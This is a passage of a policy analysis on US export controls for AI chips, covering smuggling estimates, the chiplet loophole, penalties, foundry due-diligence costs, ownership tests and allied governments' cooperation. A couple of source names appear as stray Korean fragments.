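Controls on systems create ongoing work because a data centre can take on a new customer at any time. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the November 2026 rule requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to check whether people in arms-embargoed countries own any part of their customers, directly or indirectly. Morrison Foerster says the data-centre control has no minimum level of American content. A company that resells a foreign-made server containing a controlled American chip must therefore make the same enquiries as the chip's original exporter.

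Customers can also divide their work to stay under a limit, so cloud companies would have to compare payments and usage across accounts to work out which ones belonged to the same customer. Members of a working group convened by Tang and Tran thought that if a customer could split a job among ten clusters, the limit might have to be ten times lower. That would cut the November rule's limit from 12 million TPP to 1.2 million, or about 76 H100s. Ten ordinary servers exceed that, so the rule would reach many university laboratories and start-ups. BIS would face the same problem if it lowered the 1,600 floor for chips.

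Checking where chips are would be fairly cheap. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would bar the export of advanced chips that lack a way to verify their location. CSIS estimates that a company such as Nvidia would spend under $1 million on new firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year on a network of 100 to 500 trusted servers.

Delaying a chip's replies makes it look farther away, so a delay cannot make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore. This weakens the objection from critics of the bill that users could fake a chip's location with delays. A stronger objection is that many data centres have no outside internet connection and operators rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing reply proves little. Tang and Tran suggest using location checks to decide which chips to investigate, which seems the most realistic use for them. The checks would not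 help with small dies, because the designer could leave the feature out.

### How many chips get through?

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the total from court cases, online advertisements and interviews with traders.

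CSIS cites a much larger figure of more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips reaching China through grey markets since October 2022. The two figures don't measure the same thing. Nvidia could lawfully sell downgraded chips to China for a time, so the CSIS figure may include many lawful sales.

A single company might account for a large share of the total. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline that appears with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* puts sales to China through a businesswoman linked to Megaspeed at more than $7 billion. At roughly $35,000 per processor, including its share of the server, $7 billion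 would buy 200,000 processors.

It is unclear how much of this was smuggling. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. BIS had long treated remote access as outside its rules, though Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier data centres of this kind were legal.

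The dies Huawei obtained from TSMC were a bigger loss than any of these one-year estimates. On paper, their combined performance is nearly eight times that of 140,000 H100s. Huawei got them through orders at one foundry, without moving thousands of servers across a border.

### A kilogram of silicon

The servers needed to reach the November rule's limit of 12 million TPP weigh about 12 tonnes. The same computing power in dies a tenth the size of an H100 die would weigh little more than a kilogram and fit in a briefcase. The dies would still need packaging and memory, but a customs officer who opened the briefcase could not tell what they were for.

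At about $16,000 for a wafer from TSMC's 5-nanometre-class process, each working die would cost roughly $22, so the logic for one H100 equivalent would cost about $220. A finished H100 has usually sold for $25,000 or more. Banks and customs services look for unusually valuable shipments, so a box of $22 dies wouldn't stand out to them.

A front company can also justify an order for small dies more easily than an order for a thousand AI servers. It can say the dies are for televisions, routers or cars, since plenty of honest customers order similar dies for those products. To buy the servers, it would have to explain where the data centre is and who will supply its electricity.

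In one respect small dies are easier to control, because only about five companies outside China make advanced logic in volume: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries and UMC. If TSMC turns a designer away, the designer has to adapt the design to another foundry's process, which takes many months and costs a great deal, whereas a server smuggler can just try another distributor. CSIS estimates that designing a leading AI processor on a 5-nanometre process costs more than $500 million. A small chiplet would cost less, but a front company would still need far more money and patience than someone who relabels servers.

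A custom die also leaves better evidence, because its layout shows who made it and the foundry's records show who ordered it. Investigators used this evidence to trace the die in Huawei's accelerator to Sophgo. But such evidence usually appears only after the buyer has the chips.

### Penalties that depend on price

In most large cases, the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the illegal sales. BIS imposed the maximum in February 2026 on Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, which agreed to pay about $252 million over machines that reached SMIC through South Korea. That is more than BIS's budget for the year, although the money goes to the Treasury. Huawei reportedly bought roughly $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, so the maximum in that case would be about $1 billion. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay at least that much.

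Setting the maximum penalty at twice the value of the goods works badly for small dies. The 55 wafers needed to match Huawei's full 8,192-processor system would cost about $900,000, so the maximum penalty would be $1.8 million. The same computing power in finished H100s would cost at least $100 million, which would make the maximum at least $200 million. BIS can treat each shipment as a separate violation, and prosecutors can seek prison sentences, but a foundry's financial risk from a small order is still low. Congress could fix this by basing the maximum on the computing power the parts would provide.

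In November 2024 GlobalFoundries agreed to pay $500,000 for sending $17 million of wafers, in 74 shipments, to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese packager on the Entity List. The customer was a different company, and GlobalFoundries had not recorded the packager as a party to the sale, so its screening software missed the name. GlobalFoundries reported the mistake itself, which helps explain why the penalty was only 3% of the wafers' value.

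A case over design software led to a much larger settlement. In July 2025 Cadence, an American software company, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university that was on the Entity List and had bought under another name.

Most of the well-known criminal cases concern finished products. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, some of them relabelled with an invented brand name. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people connected with the American server maker Supermicro over a scheming involving about $2.5 billion of servers. The prosecutors alleged that the group set out dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If that is true, inspectors visiting a data centre need to test whether the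 chips work as well as count the machines.

### What BIS expected the foundry rule to cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) expected the January 2025 foundry rule to bring 375 more licence applications a year, at about 29 minutes each. It also expected 1,704 other submissions, such as requests to join its lists of approved companies, taking 385 hours in total. Together these come to about 570 hours for the advanced chip industry worldwide, less than a third of one person's working year.

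These estimates cover little more than filling in forms. The 1,704 submissions average less than 14 minutes each, but the questionnaire for authorised designers alone has 21 questions, including whether public records contradict the designer's account of its business and whether its senior engineers overlap with those of a listed company. A careful answer to either could take days. Export control rules are exempt from the requirement to analyse effects on small firms, so BIS prepared no such analysis, which might have shown how many companies the rule affected.

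Foundries do most of the work under the foundry due diligence rule. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, which a former TSMC lawyer co-wrote, they must collect and report information and verify what designers and packagers tell them. The article also casts doubt on BIS's capacity to enforce the rule. It mentions reports that TSMC had stopped shipping orders for packaging in Chinese plants, even plants belonging to approved companies. A foundry that risks a billion-dollar penalty has good reason to refuse more business than the law requires, and BIS's cost estimates leave out that lost business.

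### The industry's objections

In its March 2025 comments to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected mainly to the rule's coverage of all advanced logic. It asked for an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for training AI.

That exemption would have reopened the chiplet gap, because a tenth of an H100 has about 8 billion transistors. In case BIS was worried about HBM, the association offered a narrower version that would exclude chips with HBM or something equivalent, such as connections between dies. The divided H100 would not be exempt under this version, since its dies need such connections. This would be a sensible compromise if BIS defined how fast a connection must be to count, though many ordinary server processors would also lose the exemption.

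The association also asked for relief for prototypes. Foundries often print several customers' designs on one wafer to share the cost, usually making a few hundred dies of each, and the association said the rule created a substantial burden each time they did this. As a fallback, it proposed an allowance of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user. Six hundred tenth-size dies have the computing power of about 60 H100s, which would be tolerable if it happened only once. Ten wafers filled with a single design would hold the equivalent of about 750 H100s. An annual limit on dies per customer would be safer than an allowance that resets with each run.

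The association asked BIS to leave "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but help the factory produce an even surface, out of the transistor count. This seems right in principle, though a foundry would then need the design file to tell the real transistors from the dummies. The association also asked BIS to exempt chips that a foundry makes only to test its own process, and to extend a company's approval to its subsidiaries.

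The association also objected to the timing of the packager's confirmation. A foundry that relies on an approved packager's transistor count must get the packager to confirm it before shipping the wafers. The packager hasn't received the dies by then, so it can describe only the package it plans to make. The association said an accurate statement about the final package was therefore impossible and asked BIS to drop the requirement for shipments to approved packagers.

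The plan is the earliest record of how many dies will go into each package, which is what BIS needs to know about chiplets, though the association was right that a plan is not a measurement. BIS could let the foundry ship on the basis of the plan and require the packager to confirm the count before the finished chips leave its plant. The association also pointed out that only the company that assembles the package can check the count, so a company that only tests chips should not be eligible for the approved list.

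In response to the general complaint about burden, BIS wrote that companies had often asked for more detailed guidance on how to check a chip's performance, and that the rule gave them "objective, bright-line rules". BIS also said it had created the lists of approved companies to keep low-risk sales out of the licensing system.

Since the worldwide licence requirement ended in November 2026, a foundry in Taiwan can generally send prototypes or test chips to a packager in South Korea or the United States without a licence. This removes much of the practical difficulty with the packager's statement, but not for packagers in Malaysia or Singapore.

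BIS took the opposite approach on scope when it barred Chinese designers from relying on the transistor count, however small the chip. Its summary of the new rule mentions no exemption for small chips, prototypes or dummy transistors.

Companies may also find it harder to get answers from BIS. The association had asked BIS to publish explanations quickly and to consult industry more. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reports that the Commerce Department is now concentrating on enforcement and engaging less with companies. That could raise costs for both companies and BIS, since a foundry that can't get an answer must either refuse the order or send BIS another licence application.

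### Who owns the customer?

Several of these controls depend on who owns the buyer, and American rules use different tests of ownership. For chips above the 3A090 limits, the test is whether the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that such companies need a licence for advanced chips even when they operate elsewhere. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls, but the lawyers quoted in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) considered the guidance a clarification. Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries already needed licences for these chips.

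The guidance therefore adds little against chiplets. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company doesn't need a licence under this rule to buy dies below the limits from a trader, even if its ownership is known.

The Entity List can cover weak dies too, but in general it applies only to the companies it names. A listed company can set up a subsidiary under a new name, and the subsidiary may stay unlisted for years. BIS tried to solve this in September 2025 with the affiliates rule, which extends the restrictions to any company that listed entities own by half or more, directly or indirectly. The rule adds listed entities' stakes together, so it would cover a designer owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another.

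For small dies, this rule would matter more than the May guidance, because it doesn't depend on the 3A090 limits. It would also be expensive to follow. An exporter can check a name against a list in seconds, but tracing ownership means searching company registers in several countries, and some registers are incomplete or closed to foreigners. An exporter who knew that a company on the list owned part of a customer would have to find out how much or apply for a licence.

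The affiliates rule has been on hold since November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends it until 10 January 2027. Foundries and distributors so have to be ready for a rule that may apply within weeks, or that BIS may suspend again.

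Even if the rule were in force, it would not cover a front company that a listed company controls without owning. There is no public sign that Huawei owned half of Sophgo. BIS put Sophgo itself on the Entity List in January 2025, so any foundry that checks customers' names against the list would now stop its orders, but a buyer who wants more dies can use a company that isn't listed yet. 이 describes the November changes as aimed at paper companies in third countries. They partly avoid this problem for dies because they also take into account where the designer is located.

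## Will allied governments and companies take part?

American companies design most of the finished AI chips that other countries want to buy, so controls on finished chips mainly bind American sellers. Controls on dies, packaging or memory bind the companies that supply them, most of which are foreign. The United States can claim authority over these companies or persuade their governments to adopt similar rules.

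### Who makes the parts

| Step | Main countries | Leading companies | American companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | Taiwan, South Korea | TSMC, Samsung | Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | Micron |
| Packaging | Taiwan, South Korea, Malaysia | TSMC, ASE, Samsung | Amkor, Intel |
| Chipmaking equipment | Netherlands, Japan, United States | ASML, Tokyo Electron | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA |

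TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025), a survey of export control laws in partner countries and China. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Even Micron, a US company, has made its HBM mainly in Taiwan and Japan. Malaysia does about 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing, by a widely quoted estimate. Most of that work is on ordinary chips, but Intel and China's Tongfu have plants in Penang.

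Controlling parts also changes which companies lose sales. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the foundry presumption in November 2026, TSMC reportedly stopped deliveries to Chinese designers. China has provided about a tenth of TSMC's revenue in recent years, although some of that comes from older processes that the presumption doesn't cover. Taiwan therefore bears much of the cost of a US rule.

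### American law in foreign factories

The foreign direct product rule lets BIS claim authority over these companies because none of them can run an advanced factory without American machines. TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020 because of this rule. In December 2024, BIS used the same argument to restrict Korean HBM.

CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that BIS's rules can now place a foreign-made chipmaking machine of a restricted type under American law if it contains a single chip made with American equipment. Practically every such machine contains one, including Chinese machines.

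The rule is aimed at companies in friendly countries, which have more to lose than companies in China. The US government doesn't expect the Chinese companies to obey. A foundry that defied BIS could be fined and lose its supply of spare parts. Samsung and SK Hynix also own memory factories in China, and since the start of 2026 they have needed annual American licences to equip them.

BIS exempts a country's exports from the equipment rule if its government puts the same machines on its own control list and reviews licence applications in the same way. The BIS list of 33 exempt countries includes Japan and most of the European Union. A Japanese toolmaker exporting from Japan therefore deals with officials in Tokyo instead of Washington. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not on the list.

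Officials told CSIS that the exemption was meant partly to encourage South Korea to adopt similar controls. But CSIS thought Seoul might prefer to remain under the American rule, because China would then have less reason to retaliate. If so, companies may still comply when their government refuses to pass its own law, since a company like Samsung can turn down a Chinese order and say that BIS required it.

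The foundry presumption doesn't bind traders who already hold small dies outside China, so only local law can stop them from selling those dies. Taiwan, for example, would have to use its own law to stop a sale by a trader there.

### What partners' own laws allow

Most partner countries base their export controls on international agreements, chiefly the Wassenaar Arrangement. All its members, including Russia, must agree before adding an item to the shared list, and an addition can take three years even in good conditions. The arrangement also forbids controls aimed at a particular country. Governments that want to restrict AI chips therefore have to act alone or in small groups.

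The table summarises what CSIS found in March 2025, with one later change for Taiwan.

| Partner | Can it control dies and memory as goods? | Can it block named buyers? | Can it restrict technical help to Chinese chipmakers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | yes | yes, including Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 | yes, through investment and technology laws |
| South Korea | probably, if it acts with other countries | mainly under UN sanctions | yes, for listed technologies |
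| Japan | yes | only for weapons-related reasons | only for weapons-related uses |
| Netherlands, Germany | yes | only through sanctions | only for weapons-related uses |

These governments do not need a special power over packaging services performed on their own territory, because the packager has to ship the finished product and they can control that product as a good. They could also control the loose dies that a foundry sends to a packager in China.

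Work inside China is harder to restrict. BIS requires Americans to get a licence before they help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if no American product is involved. The partners' export control laws restrict such services only for weapons-related uses, and their governments don't count advanced chip production as one. A Dutch or Japanese engineer can therefore do some work in China that an American would need a licence to do.

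Taiwan and South Korea have other laws for this purpose. A Korean company needs government approval to export any of 76 "national core technologies". Taiwan's equivalent list includes manufacturing processes at 14 nanometres or below and some packaging technologies. Taiwan has also limited its companies' investment in mainland Chinese foundries and packaging plants since 2002. Both governments wrote these laws largely to protect their own industries from Chinese competitors, so the laws are more dependable than controls adopted as a favour to the United States, at least for know-how.

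Taiwan's controls on goods fit the chiplet problem less well. According to CSIS, Taiwan's China-wide licence requirement covers 12 categories of equipment for making wafers, but not the dies cut from those wafers. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. CSIS had previously found no partner publicly listing Chinese AI and chip companies in this way. The list helps when an exporter knows who the real buyer is, but it would have missed the Sophgo order.

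Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025 to export or tranship high-performance American AI chips. A die well below the American thresholds might not count as one. In its best-known case, Singapore relied on its fraud laws. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that prosecutors charged three men with deceiving Dell and Supermicro about who would use $390 million of servers, which then went to Malaysia. Fraud laws would not cover a sale of small dies in which nobody lied to the supplier.

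CSIS concludes from its survey that partner countries could impose much broader export controls than they do, and that they mainly lack the will and staff. Officials in these countries told CSIS they had thought some restrictions on Russia would need new laws, but after the invasion of Ukraine their governments imposed them under existing ones. The same could happen with chips, though Russia was a much smaller customer for most of these countries than China is.

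### Does Washington need their consent?

Some argue that allied consent is essential because buyers will otherwise switch to suppliers beyond American reach. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) found that China's chip industry was replacing American technology with Chinese products and with equipment from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Israel and South Korea. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* judged that the October 2022 controls could have backfired disastrously if Japanese and Dutch companies had replaced the American suppliers.

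Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join the American controls in January 2023, but their own controls took effect only in July and September. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile chipmaking equipment. They imported $5 billion of it in June and July 2023, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. The agreement also left out several American restrictions, including those on technical help.

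People who think allied consent matters less point out that no foundry or HBM maker outside China can make chips without American machines. The HBM control covered Korean memory companies even though South Korea had no equivalent law, and TSMC reportedly responded to the November rule within days.

American law may work better than separate national laws. In 2019 Japan tightened its controls on exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and some Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals in South Korea. Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule to stop them. A purely Taiwanese control on dies could fail in the same way, since TSMC now has factories in Japan and the United States.

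The second argument is stronger for advanced dies and HBM. A Chinese designer whom TSMC and Samsung turn away can go to SMIC, which has limited capacity. The first argument is stronger for packaging, where Japanese and Dutch companies already sell many of the machines. BIS's claim over a packager's products weakens as the packager replaces more of its American machines.

BIS needs other governments' help to enforce its controls abroad. It can claim jurisdiction over a die in Penang, but its officers can't search a warehouse there without Malaysia's permission. In 2026 Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's local office as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that they found server racks with no processors in them. The United States could not have gathered that evidence by itself.

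Without help from local police, BIS would depend on what foreign companies notice and report, and in the Sophgo case that information came too late. A government that disagreed with the policy could make such cases harder to discover by not investigating them.

### The five countries that now need licences

The November 2026 rule added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the licensing area, but advanced chips going there don't need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The exporter only has to report the sale. An American cloud company in Johor can receive H100s without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption keeps the licence requirement on the companies that BIS considers riskier, but it also gives American companies a commercial advantage, which makes the rule harder for the five governments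 to defend at home.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatened to penalise any country that tolerates evasion of the rule. It could restrict the country's exports to the United States, require more licences for advanced chips or lower the country's status in the American export control system. It could put companies and people involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The rule's summary doesn't say how the bureau would distinguish a government that tolerates evasion from one that fails to notice it.

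BIS first acted against individual companies. On 23 November it added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, including three with Megaspeed in their names, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026).

The Asian governments mostly responded cautiously. Singapore's ministries said they were talking to affected companies and American officials about how the controls would work, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Singapore also said it did not condone companies using their connection with it to break other countries' laws. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said Thailand didn't want to become a hub for sending American chips to China and would check data centres more closely. Indonesia asked its industry how the rule might affect investment.

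Malaysia has a lot at stake because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. It first responded by saying that its data centres must comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported on the day the licensing rules took effect that companies there wanted help with them.

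Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies could go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But Malaysia would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere investing in the country and making chips for their own markets. Anwar said Malaysia had told President Trump this at a recent meeting in Manila.

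The condition Anwar described is not in BIS's summary of the November rule, which concerns chips going to Malaysia, so it may come from wider trade negotiations. Malaysia is willing to restrict American companies that American law already binds, but not a Chinese-owned packager in Penang that joins small dies for customers in China. For chiplets, that refusal matters more than the concession on American companies. BIS may still claim authority over the packager's exports, but on Anwar's terms it should not expect Malaysia to stop the plant from serving those customers.

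### Korean companies and their small customers

South Korea isn't one of the five countries, but the November rule affects its companies through the narrower foundry presumption. 이 reports that small and medium-sized chip designers had been the main users of the transistor count because they lacked the American approval that big designers have. The article's headline warns of harm to Korean foundries and packagers.

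The loss is probably modest, since designers in South Korea and most other friendly countries can still use the count. But Samsung's foundry business is much smaller than TSMC's, so Samsung has more reason to want small customers. Singapore also has a genuine chip design industry.

The effect on goodwill could be larger. In January 2025 BIS put six Korean companies on its list of approved OSATs, which gave them an advantage over unapproved packagers in competing for small designers' work. BIS has now taken away some of that work without accusing them of a mistake. It could repair much of the damage by quickly approving honest designers in Singapore and Malaysia.

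### How China puts pressure on partners

China's Commerce Ministry said on 17 November that it firmly opposed the new rule, which it accused of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. The state-affiliated *Global Times* reported the statement in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026).

China also has laws it can use to retaliate. According to CSIS, regulations China announced in 2024 gave it a counterpart to the Entity List and the power to control some foreign-made goods that use Chinese technology. In December 2024, the day after BIS published its HBM control, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025 it announced a licence requirement for foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with case-by-case review of exports for making logic chips at 14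 nanometres and below. The requirement would have directly affected TSMC and Samsung, but China suspended it a month later as part of a trade truce.

China has threatened American partners as well as the United States. Its ambassador to the Netherlands warned in 2022 that Dutch cooperation on export controls would have consequences. Such threats give governments good reason to rely on American law rather than impose their own controls. They also explain why the Netherlands and Japan describe their equipment controls as applying to every country, although the controls are widely understood to have been prompted by China.

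Besides retaliating, China can reduce its need for foreign suppliers. The CSIS article on the limits of the controls argues that they matter only while the United States and its partners have technology that China wants and needs. It adds that American and allied companies have lost substantial revenue that would otherwise help pay for research. If Chinese substitutes improve, partners will give up sales for a smaller effect on China, and persuading them to take part will become harder.

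### When Washington changes its mind

A partner government that takes part accepts lost sales and possible retaliation, and it needs some confidence that the United States will stick to the policy too. The US decision to consider H200 exports to China weakened that confidence, or at least gave reluctant governments a good argument for staying out. An H200 contains six stacks of HBM, much of it from South Korea. With an American licence, Nvidia can sell those stacks to a Chinese company as part of an accelerator, but SK Hynix can't sell the same memory to Huawei.

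The United States can defend allowing H200 sales to China while restricting loose HBM. A buyer of H200s gets a limited number of finished chips, whereas loose HBM would help Huawei build its own. But a Korean minister would find it hard to explain to voters why an American company may pay Washington a fee and sell to China while a Korean supplier must refuse the business. There is little public evidence of how far the decision to allow H200 sales has changed any partner's policy.

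The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows the risk more clearly, although its simple chips are unrelated to AI. In September 2025 the BIS rule on affiliates of listed companies extended American restrictions to Nexperia because its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List. The Dutch government took control of major decisions at the company a day later. The government said it feared losing European technology and denied acting at Washington's request. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese packaging plant, which handled most of its products, and European carmakers began to run short of parts.

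In November BIS suspended the affiliates rule, the American measure that had helped set off the crisis, and the Dutch government suspended its own order soon afterwards. By then the Netherlands had already suffered the retaliation. A government asked to restrict dies or packaging will remember this, especially if its industry also depends on packaging plants in China.

Other changes have made planning difficult too. The AI Diffusion Rule required companies around the world to prepare for a licensing system that the next administration abandoned within four months. Policy could also tighten again. Tao reports that the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett promised stricter controls if officials confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Tao also reports that the Republican congressman Michael McCaul expected both parties to support new legislation.

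A law passed by Congress would be harder for a president to trade away than a BIS rule, so it might reassure partners more than another promise from the administration would, as long as it left them some say in how the controls applied to their own companies.
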